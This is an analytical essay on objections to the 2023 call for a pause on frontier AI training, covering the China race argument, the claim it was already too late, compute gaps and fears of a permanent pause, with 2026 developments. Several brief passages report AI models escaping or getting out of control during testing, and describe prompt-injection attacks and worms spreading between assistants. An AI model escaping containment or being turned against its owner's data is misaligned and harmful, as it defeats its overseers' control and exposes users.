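On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that the CEOs had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant or what oversight they would accept. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. OpenAI did halt eight days later, for eleven days, but it was responding to a security failure, and no competitor had agreed to stop with it.

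## The objection that a pause would help China

An American order to pause would not bind a company in Beijing or Hangzhou, and for many columnists this was reason enough to reject the letter. Their argument has four steps:

1. American companies would stop training their most powerful models.
2. Chinese companies would carry on.
3. The American lead in AI would therefore shrink or disappear.
4. A smaller lead would be dangerous, because China would use powerful AI less responsibly, or against the West.

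Most of the columnists focused on whether China would pause too. They said much less about the size of the US lead, although a six-month pause is far riskier for a country that is three months ahead than for one that is two years ahead.

### How the columnists argued it

Two of the earliest columns compared AI to the atomic bomb. Peter Franklin, writing at UnHerd (2023) on the day the letter became widely known, likened a Western pause to President Roosevelt stopping work on the bomb in 1944 and hoping that Hitler and Stalin would follow. Franklin took the danger of AI seriously, but he argued that if China built the successors to GPT-4, the West would have no hope of understanding them or managing their risks. He concluded that the West had to keep "riding the tiger," however uncomfortable that was.

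The Spectator asked whether "rogue nations like China" could be trusted to follow any new rules, and concluded that if scrupulous countries stopped their research, unscrupulous ones would soon fill the gap. Its column opened with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. It reported that Einstein came to regret the letter, and said he would never have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. The Spectator took this as a lesson in how hard it is to predict the future. It is also an awkward precedent for the column's argument about China, because the Americans were racing a rival who was much further behind than they feared.

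Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *Kill the Chatbots?*, published by Diplomatic Courier in April 2023, that six months would be of little help if the worst fears about AI were valid. If the fears were overblown, he argued, a pause could do lasting damage by weakening American competitiveness or handing the field to "less responsible actors." He wrote of a government moratorium, "Good luck getting China to comply with that." His argument leaves out FLI's actual position, which was that the fears were valid and six months would be a useful start.

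In *Stop the AI Pause*, published by the R Street Institute, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole called the proposal a "unilateral halt" that could erode democracies' advantages over authoritarian competitors like China. Like Ferguson, they pointed to Soviet cheating on the treaty against biological weapons. That case shows how a country can cheat on an agreement that has no system of inspections, but it is weak evidence that a unilateral halt does harm. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and it is hard to point to anything it lost by doing so. Falling behind in AI would probably do more harm, because AI has so many civilian and military uses.

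Cowen also listed damage to national security among the drawbacks of a slowdown. *No to the AI Pause*, from the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, gave a clearer reason than most of the columns to fear a smaller lead. It argued that a breakthrough in AI could make one country dominant, much as nuclear weapons briefly made the United States dominant in the late 1940s.

The objection therefore depends on AI being very powerful, which several of the columnists who raised it did not believe. The Spectator called the alarm hysteria and ChatGPT just a tool. Strain thought people were overstating how fast AI would change the economy. If they were right, losing a few months to China would have cost American companies some sales but would hardly have been a strategic disaster. Franklin's version is more consistent, because he feared AI but was more afraid of AI that only China understood.

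### What a pause does to a lead

Suppose that one country's best models are L months ahead of another's, meaning that the follower needs L months to match what the leader can do today. Normally both advance at the same pace and the lead stays the same. Now the leader pauses for P months, while the follower continues at a fraction r of its normal speed. If r is 1, the follower carries on exactly as before, and if r is 0, it stops too. After the pause, the lead is:

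L − rP

The lead disappears once the pause lasts L / r months, where L is the lead in months and r is the follower's speed as a fraction of full speed. A seven-month lead disappears after seven months if the follower works at full speed, or fourteen if it works at half speed.

Epoch AI has estimated L with an index that combines many tests of what models can do. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The table shows how many months of each lead would remain after a six-month pause. A negative number means China would be ahead.

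| Lead before the pause | Follower at full speed (r = 1) | Half speed (r = 0.5) | Quarter speed (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 14 months | 8 | 11 | 12.5 |

If the fear is that China would overtake the United States, the columnists' conclusion is correct for only one of these combinations, a four-month lead and a rival that keeps going at full speed, though the lead shrinks in every case. The rival could even speed up, putting r above 1, if a pause drove American engineers or investors to work with it.

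The formula treats r as fixed, but a follower who learns by copying slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. Companies copy one another by reading published research, by hiring, and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger model. Take the extreme case of a follower that only copies, at a speed proportional to the gap. Such a follower normally keeps pace when it is L months behind, so when the gap is g months, its speed is g / L of normal. If the leader pauses for P months, the remaining lead is:

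L × e^(−P/L)

where e is about 2.718. For a lead of seven months and a pause of six, this comes to about 3.0 months. A fully independent follower would have cut the lead to one month.

The leader loses four months of its seven-month lead even to a follower that only copies, because the follower can still copy the leader's existing models. But such a follower can never overtake the leader, and the gap widens again toward seven months once the leader resumes training, whereas an independent follower keeps everything it gained. China's dependence on copying therefore affects whether the damage would last more than how far the lead would shrink in six months.

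The columnists overlooked that the letter called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In March 2023 every Chinese model was weaker than that, so a Chinese company could have complied fully and kept training until it matched GPT-4. Chinese participation would therefore have kept China from overtaking the United States without preserving the American lead.

### The replies

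In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered that six months was not long enough for others to catch up or, in the terms above, that L is greater than 6r. FLI did not estimate the lead. If a rival works at full speed, the lead must be longer than six months for the claim to hold. Epoch's average gap is only one month longer than that, and its smallest gap is too short. The claim was reasonable, but FLI stated it with more confidence than the evidence allows.

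FLI's other reply, that nobody "wins" with an uncontrollable system, is a better answer to the atomic bomb comparison, because a country that builds a bomb can decide when to use it, which isn't true of an uncontrollable AI. But the reply persuades only people who already believe in the danger, and it doesn't remove Franklin's worry. If a Chinese laboratory wrongly thinks its system is under control and carries on, an American pause will not protect Americans from the result.

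One common reason for wanting the more careful country to be ahead is that a lead gives it more time for testing. A country that refuses ever to give up a month of its lead gets none of this benefit. The objection is a good reason not to use up the whole lead on a pause, but a weaker reason to reject any pause that would shorten it.

Another reply to the objection is that China soon proposed its own limits on AI. On 11 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter became widely known, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content. According to David Meyer's Fortune article *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* (2023), content would have to reflect "the core values of socialism" and avoid anything that might subvert state power, and training data would have to be free of discrimination and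 respect intellectual property. Companies would also have to submit their technology for an official security assessment before offering it to the public. Shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell on the day of the announcement.

Meyer recalled that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others had said a pause would benefit only China, but China was limiting itself. Western sanctions were already keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. He doubted that the Chinese threat was "such a solid argument" against a pause.

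The rules gave some support to a lower value of r, but they covered only services for the public. A Chinese company could still train a more powerful model without releasing it, which is what the signatories wanted American companies to stop doing. The rules were also later loosened. According to *Uncomfortably close*, a press article on the rise of Chinese AI, Baidu at first let people use its chatbot only by invitation. The authorities eventually issued regulations in which they kept the socialist values but also promised to "encourage innovative development of generative AI," and Alibaba was among the first companies to take advantage of them. Meyer was right that the Chinese government cared about control as well as speed, but he overestimated how much speed it would give up.

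The blogger Scott Alexander rejected the premise that only America would stop. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause proposes talks with China on a mutual, enforceable agreement. An opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse or might sign and then cheat, but the opponent isn't interested in them.

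The supporter in Alexander's dialogue says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes three sources in support. PauseAI, which the dialogue calls the biggest activist group in the area, wants a treaty that China also signs. Yudkowsky writes in his book that the goal is for enough major powers to show they are willing to halt, so that no country is disadvantaged by stopping. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

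These quotations are good evidence about the campaigners of 2026 but weaker evidence about the letter the columnists were attacking. The Future of Life Institute addressed the letter to "all AI labs" and did not name China or any other country. Its prominent signatories included Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. The R Street authors misdescribed the letter when they called it a demand for America alone to stop.

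But the letter never said whether an American pause depended on a Chinese one. An immediate stop left no time to negotiate with Beijing, and the signatories suggested no way to bring Chinese companies in. When FLI's FAQ addressed whether other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short, which matters only if those countries keep going. It could have answered that they would be pausing too. The few companies then at the frontier were American, or American-owned in the case of DeepMind. The letter asked for a worldwide pause, but FLI defended it partly as one that the leading companies could safely begin by themselves. Alexander's complaint is therefore fair to critics of the current proposals but only partly fair to the columnists of 2023.

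### How far behind China is now

The gap narrowed in the first ten months of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI estimated that from January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla also reported a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

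In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described as close to the frontier and 40 percent cheaper. According to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index by late October, three points behind the best American model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese progress, but its figure is consistent with the Artificial Analysis ranking.

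These small differences don't hold for every skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint British and American government tests of how well the model could hack. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a complete, working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in the assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Three months later, however, a DeepSeek model came second overall in a different cybersecurity evaluation, 박 reported. The evidence is mixed on hacking, which is among the skills that matter most to people who fear a smaller lead.

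By late November the trend may have turned. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so the measurements from earlier in the year are better evidence of the current gap.

If the American lead is four months, the objection is stronger than it was on the average figures for 2023 to 2025. The effect of a six-month American pause would depend heavily on how much of China's progress is its own. The pause would put China two months ahead if China were advancing independently at full speed, but would leave the United States about 0.9 months ahead if China were only copying American work.

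Axios reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distillation on an industrial scale, allegedly using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. OpenAI has made similar accusations, according to the German broadcaster DW, which also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the laboratories they are accusing, so their claims alone shouldn't be treated as proof.

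The figures on computing power are more independent and suggest that China would struggle to lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

In November 2026 Epoch compared one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. The number, type and size of the units show how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use, which came to 286 megawatts for four buildings.

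Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. Three of the buildings were already running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

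The national figures are as lopsided as those for the two data centres, which can't represent two countries on their own. Two other Chinese sites may also match or slightly exceed Horinger. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at 0.76 of an H100 each. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's output understates what China has, because Chinese companies also have some Nvidia chips, including restricted ones that they obtained despite the export controls.

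China has stayed only months behind the United States with much less computing power, which suggests that it is using its chips very efficiently, learning a great deal from the United States, or both. Copying would become much less useful once Chinese companies drew level, and they would then have to run their own experiments with far fewer chips. A six-month American pause would therefore most likely let China close most of the gap, but China would struggle to build a lead of its own. Any compute overhang would also favour American companies, which can install far more chips during a pause.

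### Whether China would stop

The columnists thought it obvious that China would refuse to pause, and few of them offered evidence. Some later evidence suggests otherwise. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. He said they wanted to make use of AI and were building up everything from chips to applications. If Chan is right, the Chinese government has less to lose from a limit on the most powerful models than the image of a race suggests. But he was describing policymakers, and Chinese companies may have bigger ambitions.

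Chinese officials have also become more open about the danger. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted that by September 2026 both governments were expressing concern about the risks of AI. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

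The essay is evidence against the assumption that Beijing sees AI only as a prize. But it doesn't commit the government to anything, and American officials and executives have said similar things for years while American companies kept developing AI. At most, the essay makes offering talks look more worthwhile than it did in 2023.

Alexander's supporter argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause than the United States because it is losing. A mutual pause would stop the leader from getting so far ahead that nobody could catch up, which is attractive to a country that expects to lose. But it would also keep the follower in second place. The Chinese government might well prefer to keep going if it read in October that its companies were 3 percent behind, but it might prefer to talk if it expected the gap to widen to nine months. A narrower gap makes an American pause riskier and may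 also make China less willing to join one.

### The objection returns in August 2026

After the summer's security incidents at AI companies, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause on AI development. He cited cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of control during testing, and Stanford researchers' use of AI to create new viruses.

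The reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the same reasoning as the 2023 columns, but about hackers instead of China. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) argued that people who defend computer systems need better models than attackers do, because attackers can make up for a somewhat weaker model with more labour. Londoño argued that a pause would remove the defenders' lead and eventually let the attackers catch up.

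The reasoning about leads applies here too, but less exactly, because a defender's safety depends on how many weaknesses remain in its systems as well as on whose model is better. During a pause, defenders could keep using the best existing models to find and repair those weaknesses. Londoño also assumed that attackers would keep improving while the leading companies paused. That is most plausible if other developers, including Chinese ones, keep releasing stronger open-weight models, so his argument partly depends on the argument about China.

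Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, made the comparison with China directly in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, published in the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. He was answering both the letter and an article Sanders had written for Fox News. In the article, Sanders proposed that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agree on an international pause, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to limit nuclear arms. This was a mutual pause of the kind Alexander describes, although Sanders had addressed his letter only to American companies.

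Mittal did better than most of the 2023 columnists because he considered how an agreement might fail even if China did not cheat. Beijing could exempt military research, dispute American measurements, or decide that a particular model fell below the agreed limit. He complained that Sanders never explained why China would agree to hold back an industry it considers vital. He also noted that the gap between the two countries was a matter of "months, not years" and that about seven in ten open models released that year were based on Alibaba's Qwen. He thought that if America paused, Americans would use just as much AI, but more of it would be Chinese.

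Elsewhere in the column, Mittal reverted to the older argument, warning that Chinese laboratories would keep improving unless Beijing accepted and enforced comparable limits. But Sanders was asking Trump and Xi to negotiate such limits. Mittal's question about China's motives remains unanswered. Sanders's comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev doesn't answer it, because the Soviet Union was negotiating as a rough equal in nuclear weapons, while China would be agreeing to stop while it was still behind.

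## The objection that it was already too late

Parmy Olson doubted that a pause would matter even if every company obeyed it. She ended her Bloomberg column of 30 March 2023 by writing that in some ways it made no difference whether OpenAI stopped for six months, because companies were already rushing to build ChatGPT into their own systems and test it on the public.

"Too late" could mean that models already in use could not be withdrawn, or that somebody would build a more powerful model whatever anyone else decided. The columnists often moved from one claim to the other without noticing. Only the second is an objection to the letter, because the signatories had not asked anyone to withdraw anything.

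### What the columnists thought had escaped

Olson was mainly worried about plug-ins, which OpenAI had announced the week before. They connected ChatGPT to other companies' databases and software, so it could look things up, make bookings and run programs it had written. Eleven companies were trying them, including Expedia and the payments firm Klarna.

Olson asked engineers about a ChatGPT plug-in called code interpreter, which let the chatbot write and execute code. Edo Liberty, whose company was working with OpenAI on a different plug-in, said he hoped there were enough guardrails. Marco Cardoso, a Microsoft engineer, found that ChatGPT could now send requests to any server on the internet. He told it to contact only one domain, but that left safety up to the user. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for seven months, but Olson argued that its testers could have covered only a fraction of the ways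 millions of people might exploit it.

She also found the letter "odd." She wrote that the signatories called the release of chatbots rash while exaggerating what chatbots could do, and that their talk of nonhuman minds replacing us drew on the same doom-mongering as stories about killer robots. She would have preferred a letter about the power of a few secretive companies, or about artists whose work was being plagiarised without payment.

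The complaint about exaggeration looks much weaker now than it did in 2023. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 158. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was also a loss of control, though a very small one compared with the loss of civilisation. The same incident supports Olson's worry about chatbots that can act on the internet, which has held up much better than the complaint about exaggeration.

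Two other writers used the metaphor of the genie and its bottle. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar wished good luck to anyone trying to pause AI for six minutes, let alone six months. He argued that people would go on using Bing, Bard and ChatGPT, so these systems needed more training to stop them presenting false information as true. But the letter allowed training up to GPT-4's level, and its signatories wanted developers to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate and safer.

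In *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2023), Mark Sullivan thought the signatories' concerns were generally valid. But OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4 to developers, who built it into their own apps, and much of the research was available in open-source models.

OpenAI could still restrict GPT-4 or switch it off after its release, even if that angered customers, because they reached it through a service the company controlled. Sullivan's own article describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved unpredictably after its release, and within days the company limited people to five questions in a row. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks.

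The metaphor does fit open-weight models. By the time of the letter, someone had compressed a version of Meta's leaked LLaMA model to four gigabytes, small enough to run on a 2020 MacBook Air, with abilities comparable to GPT-3's. Nobody can take back copies like that, and users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out.

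### Narayanan's objection

On the day the letter became widely known, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton complained that a pause on training would do nothing about any danger already in people's apps and plug-ins. Sullivan quoted him calling the moratorium "just plain puzzling" for this reason.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They wrote that over the previous six months, making models larger had stopped being the main way to make them more useful. Developers were gaining more by chaining models together and connecting them to the outside world, so new risks would come mostly from thousands of applications. Hackers might trick a personal assistant into revealing its owner's data, or write a worm that spread from one assistant to the next, and neither attack required models more powerful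 than those already available.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave examples of carelessness. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The two wanted regulators to rely on product safety and consumer protection law, which can treat a search engine differently from a medical app. They thought containment, the approach governments take to nuclear weapons, was poorly suited to AI because AI is so much cheaper to build.

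This objection is stronger than the claim that the genie was already out of the bottle, because it identifies a problem the pause would not have addressed, but it is still mostly an argument for additional rules. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to similar criticism that people could be concerned about both present and future harms, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI.

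Narayanan and Kapoor were also only half right about where new abilities would come from. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only six points a year. They were right that size was not everything, but companies created reasoning models by training them in new ways, and a pause on training would have interrupted that work.

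The July 2026 incident is awkward for them too, because OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them, and a product-safety law might not have applied then. Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* raises a related problem. FLI's Max Tegmark wanted something like the American drug regulator to approve AI systems before sale, and the interviewer asked him whether it wasn't too late once there was a finished system to test. Tegmark answered that this was why biosafety labs exist. An AI company's closed test environment is meant to provide the same containment, and OpenAI's failed twice in 2026.

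### How many companies could build the next model

FLI's main defence was that very few developers could train anything more powerful than GPT-4, which was true in 2023. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were the largest models in Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, an early survey of training compute. Other companies may have had enough chips but used them for something else, so more companies may have been able to build a model that large than the survey shows.

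FLI's claim that six months was too short for others to catch up looks right for the companies closest behind OpenAI. A six-month pause would have ended in late September 2023, and no rival had released a model as good as GPT-4 by then. Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December, just under nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had said in May that it was training Gemini, however, so a pause would probably have delayed Google.

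The table shows how some later models compare with GPT-4, using Epoch's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 | 2.4 | No |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 12 | 0.8 | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 1.8 | Yes |
| xAI's Grok-3 | 23 | 22 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 0.3 | Yes |

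By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers. Fourteen of them have training compute estimates above GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. OpenAI made three of the fourteen, and the rest came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Zhipu AI. Another eight, all from OpenAI and Google, have no numerical estimate but probably used about as much compute as GPT-4 or more.

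The count is approximate. When a company publishes too little about a model, Epoch infers the compute from test scores. On models whose compute Epoch knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.2 × 10²⁵, could easily fall on either side of the line. The total has also grown since then. Epoch later estimated that GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's compute and Grok 4 about 24 times.

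So the number of companies that had built such models grew from one to seven in a little over two years. This supports the columnists' prediction that others would build them, but less strongly than it seems to, because all seven companies, five of them American, were working with no pause in force. The figures don't show how many would have gone ahead if their own government had told them to stop, or if OpenAI and Google had stopped first.

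### The falling cost of catching up

Matching GPT-4 soon took much less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146 on Epoch's index, 20 points more than the original GPT-4, and was trained with about a fifth of the compute. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level must therefore have halved at least every 14 months, and probably much more often, since V3.2 is a far better model.

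Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes two more signs of this. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. That August, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

Much smaller open-weight models overtook GPT-4 on tests long before any open-weight model exceeded it in size. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and identifies Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, as the first larger open-weight model.

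How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three. It also put the gap at eight points, and the frontier, rising 14 points a year, takes almost seven months to gain that many. The two estimates can differ because progress comes in jumps, so a lag in months depends heavily on when each company happened to release a model.

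Other tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 sets of test questions. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public sets and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The private results deserve more weight, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. These recent figures all fall between four and ten months, and even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

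### Few leaders, many followers

Only a few companies can build the best models, because the leaders keep spending more. But repeating what they achieved a year earlier keeps getting cheaper, so many people can soon download a model that is nearly as good.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These sums cover both training models and running them for customers, so a single model costs less, but few organisations could pay even a small part of either sum. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's computing spending quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples.

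Suppose the leader's training budget triples each year, while the cost of matching any given model falls by two thirds, a figure used here only for illustration. A model that cost the leader $100 million a year ago now costs a rival about $33 million to match, while the leader is spending $300 million on the next one. A rival with a ninth of the leader's budget can therefore build what the leader had a year ago.

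More generally, if the leader's budget grows by a factor g each year and the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor h, a rival with a share b of the leader's budget trails by this many years:

log(1/b) / log(g × h)

If g and h are both 3, a company with a third of the leader's budget is six months behind, and one with 1/81 of it is only two years behind. Copying through distillation would shorten these delays, and a leader that kept its methods secret would lengthen them.

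If the leader stops for six months while its rivals' budgets keep tripling each year, any rival with at least a third of the leader's budget will draw level by the end. Under the letter's terms, that rival would then have to stop too, so more companies would reach the limit but none would pass it. FLI was right to expect little catching up during the pause. But a longer pause would require more companies to comply, including some in countries that had never agreed to one.

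A pause would change very little at first behind the frontier. Models as capable as GPT-4 would keep getting cheaper and would run on laptops more or less on schedule. The pause would delay the models that came next. If the leading developers reach a new ability six months later, companies that learn from them will probably release their cheaper versions later too. Fast diffusion is therefore a reason to act at the frontier before an ability exists, because it may be available as a free download less than a year after it first appears.

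Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, even if it helps hackers. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for security fixes before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the weakness it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch reported that Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can respond by speeding up their updates.

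Six months is a short delay, however. At the recent rate of progress, models gain about seven points on Epoch's index in that time, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yoshua Bengio answered the objection that it was too late by asking Sullivan, "Is it too late to do something about climate?" He said that acting 30 years ago would have been easier and that waiting longer makes the damage worse.

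Bengio's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being late is a reason to do nothing, but it is a weaker defence of this particular pause. Every tonne of carbon that people don't emit helps a little by itself, whereas six months without training helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to write safety rules or repair vulnerable software.

### Cowen's version in 2026

In August 2026 Tyler Cowen returned to the subject in The Free Press, an American online publication. A friend had asked him what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he had answered, "Not much." He accepted that economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed, but thought "the logic of artificial intelligence" would matter most in setting the pace.

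He was mostly concerned with a financial crash. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. AI companies were spending billions in the hope of revenue that had yet to arrive, and he thought one or more of them might go bankrupt. But Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, and builders kept building homes after the housing bubble burst. He argued that the foundation on which companies build AI models would also survive a crash and keep growing.

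These examples show that a technology can survive its investors' losses, but they are poor evidence about a deliberate pause. After a crash, nobody is trying to stop the technology, and people invest again once prices are low enough, whereas a government that bans large training runs can keep the ban in place.

Cowen had given a different reason in March. According to the summary on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* argued that slowing down was tempting for the government but that America's enemies would not slow down. An agreement with those enemies could remove that obstacle, but it would not help if the pace comes from the logic of the technology.

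Recent events fit his prediction so far. Despite their halts in training, OpenAI and Anthropic had new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, ready for Epoch AI to test by mid-November. Funding has also been plentiful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

The strongest evidence against Cowen would be a halt of at least six months by all the leading companies, during which no outsider passed the agreed limit. That would disprove the claim that somebody will always build the next model. It would also count against him if governments or companies decided to slow down while they still had the chips and money to continue, and progress on Epoch's index then fell well below 14 points a year. If progress fell because they had run out of money or electricity, he would be wrong about the pace,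 but that wouldn't show whether people can choose to pause.

The 2026 halts were too short to test any of this. At the usual rate of progress, models would gain only about half a point on the index over the longer of OpenAI's two halts, and a single model's score is uncertain by several points.

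## The objection that a pause would be costly and hard to end

The main argument at Bloomberg Opinion, made by both the columnist Tyler Cowen and the section's editors, was that a six-month pause might never end. The editors had almost no objection to a six-month pause in itself. Cowen raised the worry in 2023, and by 2026 he thought that not much could stop AI. The two views are consistent, because the United States might stop its own companies for good while AI development continued elsewhere.

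### Cowen's case

Cowen first replied to the letter in a short blog post, *The permanent pause?*. He quoted the signatories' list of seven measures and wrote that few people opposed most of them, but he saw no practical way to achieve them. He asked whether regulation had ever worked so well, even in simpler areas, how long it would all take, and how well the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt-ceiling crisis, let alone AI. He also wondered whether America might end up with a regulator "as good as the CDC," a sarcastic comparison, since many people blamed the CDC, the national public health agency, for a slow start to Covid testing.

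The title alludes to an old Washington saying that nothing in politics is so permanent as the temporary. Cowen complained that the signatories had ignored political economy, which studies how politicians, officials and interest groups respond to incentives. Officials would have an incentive to prolong a pause, because they would be blamed if they let training restart and something went wrong, but hardly anyone would blame them if the pause made a medicine arrive two years late.

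Cowen also doubted that companies could stop making progress and still improve their safety testing. Researchers learn about a model's faults mostly by studying the model, so this is a serious objection to a long pause. It is a weaker objection to a six-month pause, because researchers could have kept studying GPT-4.

In his column of 3 April, Cowen predicted that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage national security, drive talented people out of some of America's most innovative companies, and achieve very little. He argued that even a voluntary pause would attract attention from regulators and Congress as soon as companies announced it, and might lead to investigations. Once politicians had taken sides, they might extend the delay indefinitely. He asked what proof would be enough to let progress resume.

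Cowen argued that people might learn little in six months, using the example of an imagined pause on social media in 2006. The effects of social media were hardly obvious then, he wrote, and people still dispute them, so six months of thought would not have got anyone much further. Niall Ferguson quoted the passage in the column that BusinessWorld reprinted.

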